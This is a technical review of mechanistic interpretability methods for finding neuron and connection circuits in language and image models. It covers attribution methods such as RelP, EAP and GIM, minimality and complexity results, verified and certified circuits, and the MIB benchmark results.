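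A gradient between two neurons can pass through other MLPs. If A affects B only through C, an ordinary gradient produces a connection from A to B as well as those from A to C and from C to B, so it counts the same influence twice. The best version of RelP blocks gradients through the MLPs in between and keeps only direct effects. It reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 of the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, but a diagram of that size would be unreadable. Arora and colleagues call this 10% of the candidates, though it is 20% of the 500,000 they state as the maximum.

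### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example from Arora and colleagues is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier traced these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained for conversation.

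Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits, with a baseline of zero. This sum gives credit to neurons that raise several plausible answers together, unlike a difference between two answers. They removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand and kept those that scored at least 0.5% of the metric, which left 257 for the Dallas question. These scores must add up to at least 128% of the metric. The total can exceed 100% without violating conservation because the same credit can pass through neurons in several layers and count once in each, and neurons with negative scores offset some of it.

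From the 257, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
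| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" in every description |
| Say Austin | 3 | In one case, words ending in "un" |

The group names are more specific than the neurons in them. Neither neuron in the Dallas group is specific to Dallas, and one in the Austin group relates to the sound of a word ending rather than to the city.

To test the groups, the experimenters multiplied the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State", and the changes matched the labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. The experimenters then varied the activation of a single "Say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. On most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state,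 such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

The single-neuron result is the strongest part of the case because it uses one neuron, a moderate range of values and many questions. The six groups are weaker evidence because their 23 neurons are only 9% of those that passed the threshold, and the analysts chose them for having descriptions that made sense. That selection was likely to produce a story about Dallas, Texas and capitals. Steering shows that the chosen neurons can change the answer, particularly at four times their normal activation or with the sign reversed, but not that the model normally relies on them more than on the other 234. Showing this would require measuring the faithfulness and completeness of the 23 alone and comparing them with other sets of 23 from the same list.

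### An independent check on Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether RelP's top neurons depend on its approximations. The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". They ranked the neurons with RelP and again with eight steps of integrated gradients, and the two lists shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. A RelP pass at one token position took about 40 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about two minutes for integrated gradients.

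The overlap is reassuring because integrated gradients does not freeze any part of the network. It does not validate the half rule, since Pythia's MLPs have no gated product. Agreement between two gradient methods is also weaker evidence than agreement with exact effects. The choice of method matters more for lower-ranked neurons. When Yao and colleagues let gradients flow through later MLPs instead of blocking them, 42 of RelP's top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

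Their final circuit has the 18 neurons and one attention head. They started with 21 candidates, most from RelP and a few hand-picked with other methods, and removed the three that made the least difference. Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages cut the model's preference for the right verb by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. Swapping in the circuit's activations from the contrasting sentence moved the preference to −2.29, 83% of the way to the value for that sentence.

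Much of this is due to the head, which alone accounts for 67% on the first test and 68% on the second. It is better to measure the neurons by what they add to the heads. The 16 highest-ranked neurons gave 52% of the improvement that a pool of 1,024 neurons gave on the first test, and 65% on the second. These shares were only 12% and 18% early in training, when the model already handled agreement well.

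The number of neurons a circuit needs depends partly on training. Pythia-1B needed about 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both tests after 2,000 training steps, but only about 31 at the end of training. Across ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the final number ranged from 6 to 255. A count like the 200 in Llama therefore applies to one trained network at one threshold, and is only weak evidence of how many neurons agreement requires in general.

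### Are neurons the right unit?

SAEs became popular because researchers doubted that individual neurons could be understood. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit to study because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

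In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says the network was not storing the car there, because no later neuron reads that combination back out. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role grows by association. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

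Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for one concept and negative for another counts as two poles with one job each. Arora and colleagues also describe the two signs separately. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a *Titanic* neuron activates strongly for the ship, but weakly for other voyages and steam engines. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and is better read as a rough impression than as a measurement.

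*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution is more relevant to attribution than what activates it, because an attribution score measures the neuron's effect on the output.

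The number of neurons involved is also in dispute. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

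These numbers are consistent with a circuit of 200 neurons. The reply counts the neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The agreement test measures only the difference between two verb forms, with everything outside the circuit held at its average. A model can need a hundred thousand neurons for the first task and a few hundred for the second. But the larger number suggests that one small circuit explains little of a model's activity.

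*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, captured more of the function of the early image network AlexNet than neurons did and were easier for people to interpret. This result may not carry over to language models, because AlexNet is much older and Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mess in early image networks to their architecture. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model about as well as trained methods.

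Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a list of single neurons might not be enough to explain a fact. In their first study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. Clear labels make such a group easier to understand once it is found, but they do not show which neurons have to change together.

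## Searching for a set of neurons instead of ranking single ones

To find neurons that have to change together, a researcher has to score whole sets, and the best set is often not the one at the top of a ranking. Suppose that four neurons are all at 1, that the baseline is 0, and that the metric is

min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.4 × h3 + 0.3 × h4

The full network outputs 1.7. Removing h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output, so ranking neurons by single removals puts h3 and h4 first. Ranking them by single restorations puts h1 and h2 first, as do Shapley values and integrated gradients, which assign the four neurons scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

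| Pair | Metric when only this pair stays | Fall in the metric when this pair goes |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| h1 and h3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| h3 and h4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best pair to keep is h1 and h3 (or, equally, h2 and h3), but none of these rankings puts either pair at the top. Adding h2 to a circuit that already contains h1 gains nothing. The best pair to remove is h1 and h2. A ranking has only one top pair, so no single ranking of this network's neurons can give both the best pair to keep and the best pair to remove.

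### What preserves the output and what produced it

Searching over sets of neurons requires a definition of a good set, and an obvious definition can fail. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues compared two definitions in image networks. For each image, they looked for a pathway, a subnetwork that connects the input to the output.

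The first definition, the pruning objective, selects at most κ neurons so that the output with only those neurons is as close as possible to the original. Earlier researchers had used it to discard about 87% of VGG-16, a standard image network, without changing the prediction. The second definition scores each neuron's contribution to the output and keeps the neurons with the highest scores. Khakzar and colleagues tried two scores: the absolute value of activation times gradient, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero with 50 steps.

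The two definitions can disagree because many neurons in these networks are at exactly 0 on any given image. Suppose that p and q are both 1 and feed two later neurons:

u = max(0, p) and d = max(0, q − 2p), with the metric u + d

On this input u is 1, d is 0 and the metric is 1. Keeping only p and u preserves the metric, and so does keeping only q and d, because d rises to 1 once p is removed. The pruning objective is therefore the same for both pathways, although d was inactive on the original input. Activation times gradient gives p and u a score of 1 each, and q and d a score of 0.

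Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm to show that a search can select many neurons that were inactive on the original image. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect and never removes an inactive one. When it had cut VGG-16 to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive on the original image. Since they designed the algorithm to find such pathways, the 69% shows what is possible under the objective, not what an ordinary search would find. Distillation guided routing, an existing method, is a fairer test. When it started from the full network, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been inactive. When it started from random values, its pathways matched the active neurons less closely.

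The count of inactive neurons isn't evidence for the contribution scores, because both scores multiply by the activation and so always give an inactive neuron 0. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to a pathway and generated an image that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons removed, the pathways chosen by contribution produced images of figs. The pathways chosen by pruning produced something like noise, except for distillation guided routing started from the full network. The test depends on how one judges a generated picture, but the scoring doesn't guarantee the result.

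They also used the pathways to identify important pixels. They held every neuron outside the pathway at its actual value and took the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Removing the pixels this method rated least important changed the output less than removing those rated least important when the same scores were applied directly to pixels. When they removed the pixels rated most important and retrained the network, accuracy fell about as much as it did with Grad-CAM, an established method. They did not run these tests on pruned pathways, so the results support choosing neurons by contribution but do not show that pruned pathways lack the same information.

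Khakzar and colleagues call a pathway like q and d an artificial construct, and it is one if the goal is to explain what produced the output. But q and d would take over if p failed, so a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about them. Contribution scores miss this backup pathway, so choosing neurons by contribution avoids one fault of the pruning objective but does not solve the problem of redundancy.

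### Removing neurons one at a time

Greedy removal works with sets directly. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023 to automate circuit discovery. It removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Each decision depends on which components have already been removed, whereas a top-k circuit, like those in Llama, comes straight from a ranking.

The result can still be larger than necessary. In the four-neuron example, suppose a circuit must keep the metric at 0.7 or more. A search that tests the neurons in order removes h1 and then h2, which leaves the metric at exactly 0.7. It must then keep both h3 and h4, even though h1 alone would have given 1.0.

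Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a greedy search removes no neurons. Three neurons all have the value x, and the output is v1 − v2 + v3. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing v1 and v2 together does not, because they cancel.

They distinguish four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, removing at least one particular neuron breaks the behaviour.
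- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single neuron breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of neurons breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that works.

All three neurons in the cancellation example form a locally minimal circuit, while h3 and h4 form a subset-minimal circuit twice the size of the smallest one. One pass of greedy removal does not guarantee any of the last three properties. Repeating the passes until no more neurons can be removed guarantees local minimality.

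One pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding neurons to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Cancellation violates monotonicity, since v3 works alone but fails when v1 is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit must work over a range of inputs and replacement values, the replacement range includes the input range, and any two partial sets of activations that the network can produce can also occur together. The last condition is very demanding because the earlier layers of a deep network fix the activations of the later ones, so most combinations of activations from different inputs cannot occur.

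### Learned masks and groups of neurons

Greedy removal needs at least one test per neuron. A learned mask instead gives every neuron an adjustable gate and changes all the gates together by gradient descent. Distillation guided routing minimises

difference from the original output + γ × sum of the gates

where γ sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem, with the connections in a transformer as the candidates.

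The gates can be fractions, which makes gradient descent possible but can leave redundant neurons with partial gates instead of selecting one. With the metric min(1, h1 + h2), gates of 1 and 0 give the same value and the same penalty as gates of 0.5 and 0.5, so the result depends on the starting values. From 1 and 1, the penalty lowers both gates equally until they reach about 0.5 each. From 0.9 and 0.3, it lowers them to about 0.8 and 0.2. Keeping only neurons with gates above 0.4 would then select both neurons in the first case and one in the second.

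Another approach groups neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an objective defined on a whole set of neurons in an image network. It takes the image patches that activate a target neuron most strongly, then looks for a limited number of neurons in the previous layer whose joint removal would change that list of patches the most.

Testing every set of neurons is infeasible, so Cao and colleagues rank the neurons by integrated gradients, keep those with the highest absolute scores, and cluster them into groups that respond to similar visual features. The grouping makes the result easier to read, but because it comes after the ranking, it can't recover a discarded neuron. On Pythia, Kramár and colleagues tested blocks and hierarchical searches, which instead start by testing groups in order to find single neurons.

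### Finding the smallest circuit from the sets that break it

An exact search can use failures to find the smallest working circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a set of neurons a blocking set if every circuit that excludes the whole set fails. Every working circuit must therefore contain at least one neuron from each blocking set. If monotonicity holds, the smallest selection that includes a neuron from every blocking set is the smallest working circuit.

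In the four-neuron example, the required metric is 0.7. Removing any one or two neurons leaves the metric at 0.7 or higher, so a blocking set must have at least three neurons. Removing h1, h2 and h3 leaves 0.3, and removing h1, h2 and h4 leaves 0.4, so both are blocking sets. Both contain h1 and h2, so either neuron alone covers them. The method thus finds the one-neuron circuit that greedy removal missed.

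The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one neuron, then two, and so on. If it stops early, the selection may not yet work as a circuit, but its size is a lower bound for any circuit that does. If a greedy search finds a circuit of that size, it is therefore the smallest possible. The table compares the procedures for a layer of 14,336 neurons, where a check means testing one candidate circuit.

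| Procedure | What it examines | Work for 14,336 neurons | Guarantee for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | Each neuron's score | 1 gradient run, or 50 for integrated gradients | None |
| Ranking, then grouping | Each neuron's score | Similar to top k, plus clustering | None |
| Learned mask | All gates together | One optimisation run | None |
| Binary search | Stretches of one fixed ordering | About 14 checks | Quasi-minimal |
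| Greedy removal, one pass | One removal at a time | 14,336 checks | Subset-minimal if monotonic |
| Greedy removal, repeated | One removal at a time | Up to 103 million checks | Locally minimal |
| Blocking sets of up to three | Every set of one, two or three | Up to 491 billion checks | Lower bound on size if monotonic |

Binary search takes so few checks because it removes neurons in bulk. It puts them in order, removes the first half, and then tries removing more or fewer depending on whether the behaviour persists. It stops where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. That neuron is essential to the circuit, but any number of the other neurons left in it could be superfluous.

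### Which questions are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that there are limits to how far better algorithms can close the gap between fast searches and exact ones. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of MLP layers, and asked how the time needed to answer a question about a network must grow with the network's size.

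| Question | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most u neurons give the same output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every removal of at most k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit works and contains one known essential neuron? | Polynomial time | Open |
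| Which circuit works and has no removable subset, whatever its size? | Open | Open |

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. No polynomial-time method exists for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every possible input.

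The proof for the first question turns a known hard problem, finding k people in a crowd who all know one another, into a network. An input neuron activates one neuron for each person. Each pair of people who know each other also has a neuron, which is active only if the neurons for both people are active. The output neuron needs k(k − 1)/2 active pair neurons. For k = 3, three people who all know one another give a circuit of eight neurons: three for the pairs, three for the people, the input and the output. Any other three pairs involve at least four people, so their circuit has at least nine neurons. A method that could always find the smallest circuit quickly would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

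Adolfi and colleagues find that the search remains hard even when the network is shallow or only small circuits are sought. Approximation doesn't help much either. For the first two questions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, or get as close as one likes in percentage terms by running longer. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could always stay within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice.

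Some useful questions are still feasible to answer. Finding single neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another takes polynomial time, because each neuron can be checked separately. The redundancy question is manageable if the suspected set is small, because 20 neurons have only about a million subsets, regardless of the network's size. For a single input, the first two problems can also be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which have good solvers.

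These results apply to the worst possible network, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make working circuits more common and so easier to find, though they consider the evidence so far discouraging. They argue that ACDC, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this helps explain why automated methods sometimes give interesting results and yet return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

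### Circuits with proofs

Most tests of a circuit use a sample of inputs, so the circuit might fail on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. They ran it on the network and the circuit together, with the same image as input to both. They then removed components greedily, dropping one only if the verifier could prove that the two outputs for the correct class would stay within a set tolerance of each other for every small change to the pixels.

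The networks were tiny. The table compares circuits from ordinary sampling with circuits from the verifier. "Robust" is the percentage of sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole range, as all the verifier's circuits are proved to do.

| Task | Candidates | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proved: size | Proved: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |
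| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |

Sampling took less than a third of a second in each case. Circuits needed one to three more components on average to be proven correct, so the sampled circuits were only slightly too small. But most of these failed somewhere within a narrow range of inputs, which is a serious reason to doubt circuits that have passed only a sampled test.

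The proof for each circuit covers only small neighbourhoods around three images. For digits and CIFAR-10, it also allows the correct class's logit to differ from the original by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes five times as large on the digits, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

They also proved circuits robust to changes in the replacement values by letting the neurons outside the circuit take any values the network could produce over a range of inputs. Only 33% of the CIFAR-10 circuits chosen with ordinary mean replacement met this standard. The proved circuits took about 90 minutes each to compute and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network. On the digits, the proved circuits were smaller than those from the other methods, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero replacement and 19.2 for mean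 replacement.

In a separate test on 50 digit images, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave a lower bound on circuit size. Some greedy circuits matched this bound, so greedy removal can find the smallest circuit, at least in a network with 31 neurons.

None of this is close to feasible for a large language model. The CIFAR-10 proofs took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass over 14,336 neurons would take about a week. Each proof would also be far harder in a larger network, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers.

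### Circuits that survive changes to the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee that scales much further. It guarantees that the method will still choose the same components if a researcher adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find a circuit.

Their procedure works with any circuit-finding method. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with a statistical margin for sampling error. If the method neither selects nor rejects it that consistently, the procedure abstains and leaves it out. The number of edits the guarantee covers is

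r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.6, a changed example appears in only 40% of the runs, so one edit can affect at most 40% of the selections. A component selected in more than 95% of the runs will therefore still be selected in more than 55%, a majority. Two edits could affect 64% of the runs, so the guarantee covers only one edit.

This argument shows that most runs would still select a previously certified component, which is weaker than Anani and colleagues' conclusion that the certified circuit stays unchanged. A share of 55% is a majority but falls well short of the 95% required for inclusion, so a rerun on the edited data could abstain on that component.

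The method is practical for much larger networks than the verifier can handle. Anani and colleagues applied it to 3,840 filters in the image network ResNet-101, 9,216 MLP outputs in a vision transformer, and 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. On ResNet-101, certifying a circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for finding an ordinary one. They computed each image's scores once and reused them, because repeating the whole search 1,000 times would have taken 1,007 seconds. This shortcut suits methods that average scores over examples, but greedy removal would need new measurements for each subset of the data.

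For GPT-2, the guarantee covered up to 59 edits, at a deletion probability of 0.99. But each task had only 100 prompts, so a run would keep one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none. It is unclear what one could learn about the task from the circuits found in those empty runs. The ResNet-101 guarantee covered only one edit, but it is easier to interpret because each run kept about 20 of 50 images.

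Certification also made the circuits smaller. On the task of naming who receives an object, GPT-2 needed 12.9% of its connections to reach full accuracy with the certified method and 30% with the uncertified one. In ResNet-101, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the filters and classified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while ordinary circuits kept 70% of the filters and classified 83% correctly.

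These accuracies do not measure faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested each image circuit only on pictures of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always answered with that class could get a perfect score. A faithful circuit would also reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%.

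## How far the results hold: benchmarks, repeated runs and other models

Most researchers test a circuit-finding method on networks, tasks and measures of their own choosing, so it is hard to tell which method works best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four kinds of task: naming the person who receives an object, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the easy and challenge versions of a collection called ARC. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

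Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections. The evaluation sets everything outside a circuit to its value on a contrasting input and measures faithfulness using a difference in logits. Two scores summarize faithfulness across all sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is perfect.

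Suppose circuits with less than half the connections have a faithfulness of 1.5 and larger ones have a faithfulness of 1. The CPR is then 1.25 and the CMD is 0.25. If the smaller circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5, the CMD would still be 0.25 but the CPR would be 0.75. CPR is therefore higher for circuits that outperform the full network, which makes it useful for finding helpful parts. CMD is better for judging whether a circuit explains what the network does.

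Neither score is a good measure of very small circuits. Both use a linear scale for size, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the area. Half the area lies between the largest tested circuit and the full network, where the calculation assumes a straight line. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any tested size would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random circuits get. The quality of a circuit as small as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement would hardly affect either score.

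### Attribution along connections

The benchmark's main unit is the connection, or edge, between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP layer. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from u to v as

score = (clean output of u − contrasting output of u) × gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v

The outputs are lists of numbers, so the method multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. A positive score means the connection supports the answer. As in ordinary attribution patching, one backward pass covers every connection.

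Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that gradient with an average of gradients at several points (five in the benchmark). One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the input token embeddings from their values on the contrasting prompt to their values on the clean one, and recomputes all the activations at each point. This takes five rounds of computation, whatever the size of the network. The other version, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations directly, one layer at a time. This takes five rounds per layer, or 160 for Llama.

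EAP-IG-inputs is almost the same as conductance, as Arora and colleagues point out, but it averages the metric's slope along the path before multiplying by the change in a component's output. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the slope is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. Conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the output's change at that step and adds up the results, which gives 4. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average slope of 2 by the total change of 1, which gives 2. The two methods agree if the output changes at a steady rate. Otherwise, the EAP-IG-inputs scores need not satisfy conservation.

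### The ranking, and what it covers

Arora and colleagues later added RelP, their single-pass method with a simplified gradient, to the benchmark's results for Llama. The table shows CMD, where lower is better.

| Method | What it scores | Recipient | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
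| EAP | Connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| RelP | Connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching | Single output entries | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | Single output entries | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

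Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs had the best average CMD and CPR across all the models. On Llama alone, plain EAP has a slightly better average CMD, 0.08 against 0.10, but a worse CPR on every task. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average CMD of 0.08 only ties with EAP's. They also reported only the RelP variant that performed best.

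In the last two rows, which seem unfavorable to neurons, Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any entry of a component's output. For an MLP, those entries are the compressed outputs, which needed circuits about 100 times as large as the hidden activations did in the agreement test. The rule for measuring size also puts these neurons at a disadvantage, because including one entry counts as including a share of every connection that leaves its component. The benchmark's ranking therefore applies to connections between heads and whole MLP layers, and doesn't show which method is best for MLP neurons. The best evidence on other models comes from Arora and colleagues, who repeated their agreement test on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Circuits of hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and remained competitive with circuits of SAE features.

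In the benchmark's second track, researchers look for where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better there than plain entries of the residual stream, which are not MLP neurons. For the answer to easy ARC questions in Gemma, swapping selected entries changed the output as predicted 82% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for selected SAE features.

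More surprisingly, patching each connection separately, which measures its exact effect, did not always produce good circuits. On the recipient task, the CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs achieved 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to implement a known circuit, so they could check each connection against the right answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, exact measurement scored 0.28 and EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81. Exact measurement is so slow that they used fewer examples for it, which may explain part of the gap. They also suggest a more fundamental reason, which is that the effect of removing each connection alone is an imperfect guide to the effect of removing many at once.

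### What the shared task added

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams. All eight methods find circuits made of connections or of whole paths through the network.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. It reached a CPR of 2.43 on the recipient task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs alone. They submitted results for only three of the 11 combinations.

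Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected connections. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value, and they chose the set with an optimisation program instead of adding connections greedily. They also discarded connections whose scores had an unstable sign. Their entry had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 on the recipient task in Qwen, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP. Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output, which worked well on the recipient task for GPT-2 (0.02) but badly for Qwen (0.57).

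Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. Their comparison ignores running time, even though it includes both an average of four methods and a single backward pass.

### Compensation, and a method that corrects for it

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, report the best results yet on the circuit track. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate what happens when many components change together. It targets cases where the rest of the network compensates for a missing part. They also identify a form of compensation within attention.

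Suppose a token attends to three others with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and receives the values 1, 1 and 0 from them. The output is 0.98. If an experimenter blocks attention to the first token, the softmax shifts nearly all its weight to the second, which carries the same value, and the output falls by only 0.02. Blocking both lowers it by 0.98. The gradient for the first token's logit is also tiny, because

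gradient = weight of this token × sum over other tokens of (their weight × difference in value)

Only the third token differs in value here, and it has hardly any weight, so the gradient is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

GIM recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. At a temperature of 2, the weights become roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient doubles to 0.02. The gradient is still far below the joint effect, but the increase raises the token's rank relative to components without such a backup. Edin and colleagues chose the technique because it worked in experiments, rather than deriving it from the joint effect.

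Normalisation also compensates when a component is removed, as Rushing and Nanda had found earlier. Suppose one component adds 3 to one entry of the residual stream and another adds 4 to a second entry. Normalisation divides both entries by the vector's length, 5, which gives 0.6 and 0.8, and the metric is their sum, 1.4. Without the first component the length is only 4, so the second entry grows from 0.8 to 1 and the metric falls by just 0.4. GIM, like RelP, holds the length at 5 and estimates a fall of 0.6. Its estimates for the two components, 0.6 and 0.8, add up to the full 1.4, while the exact effects are 0.4 each and add up to 0.8.

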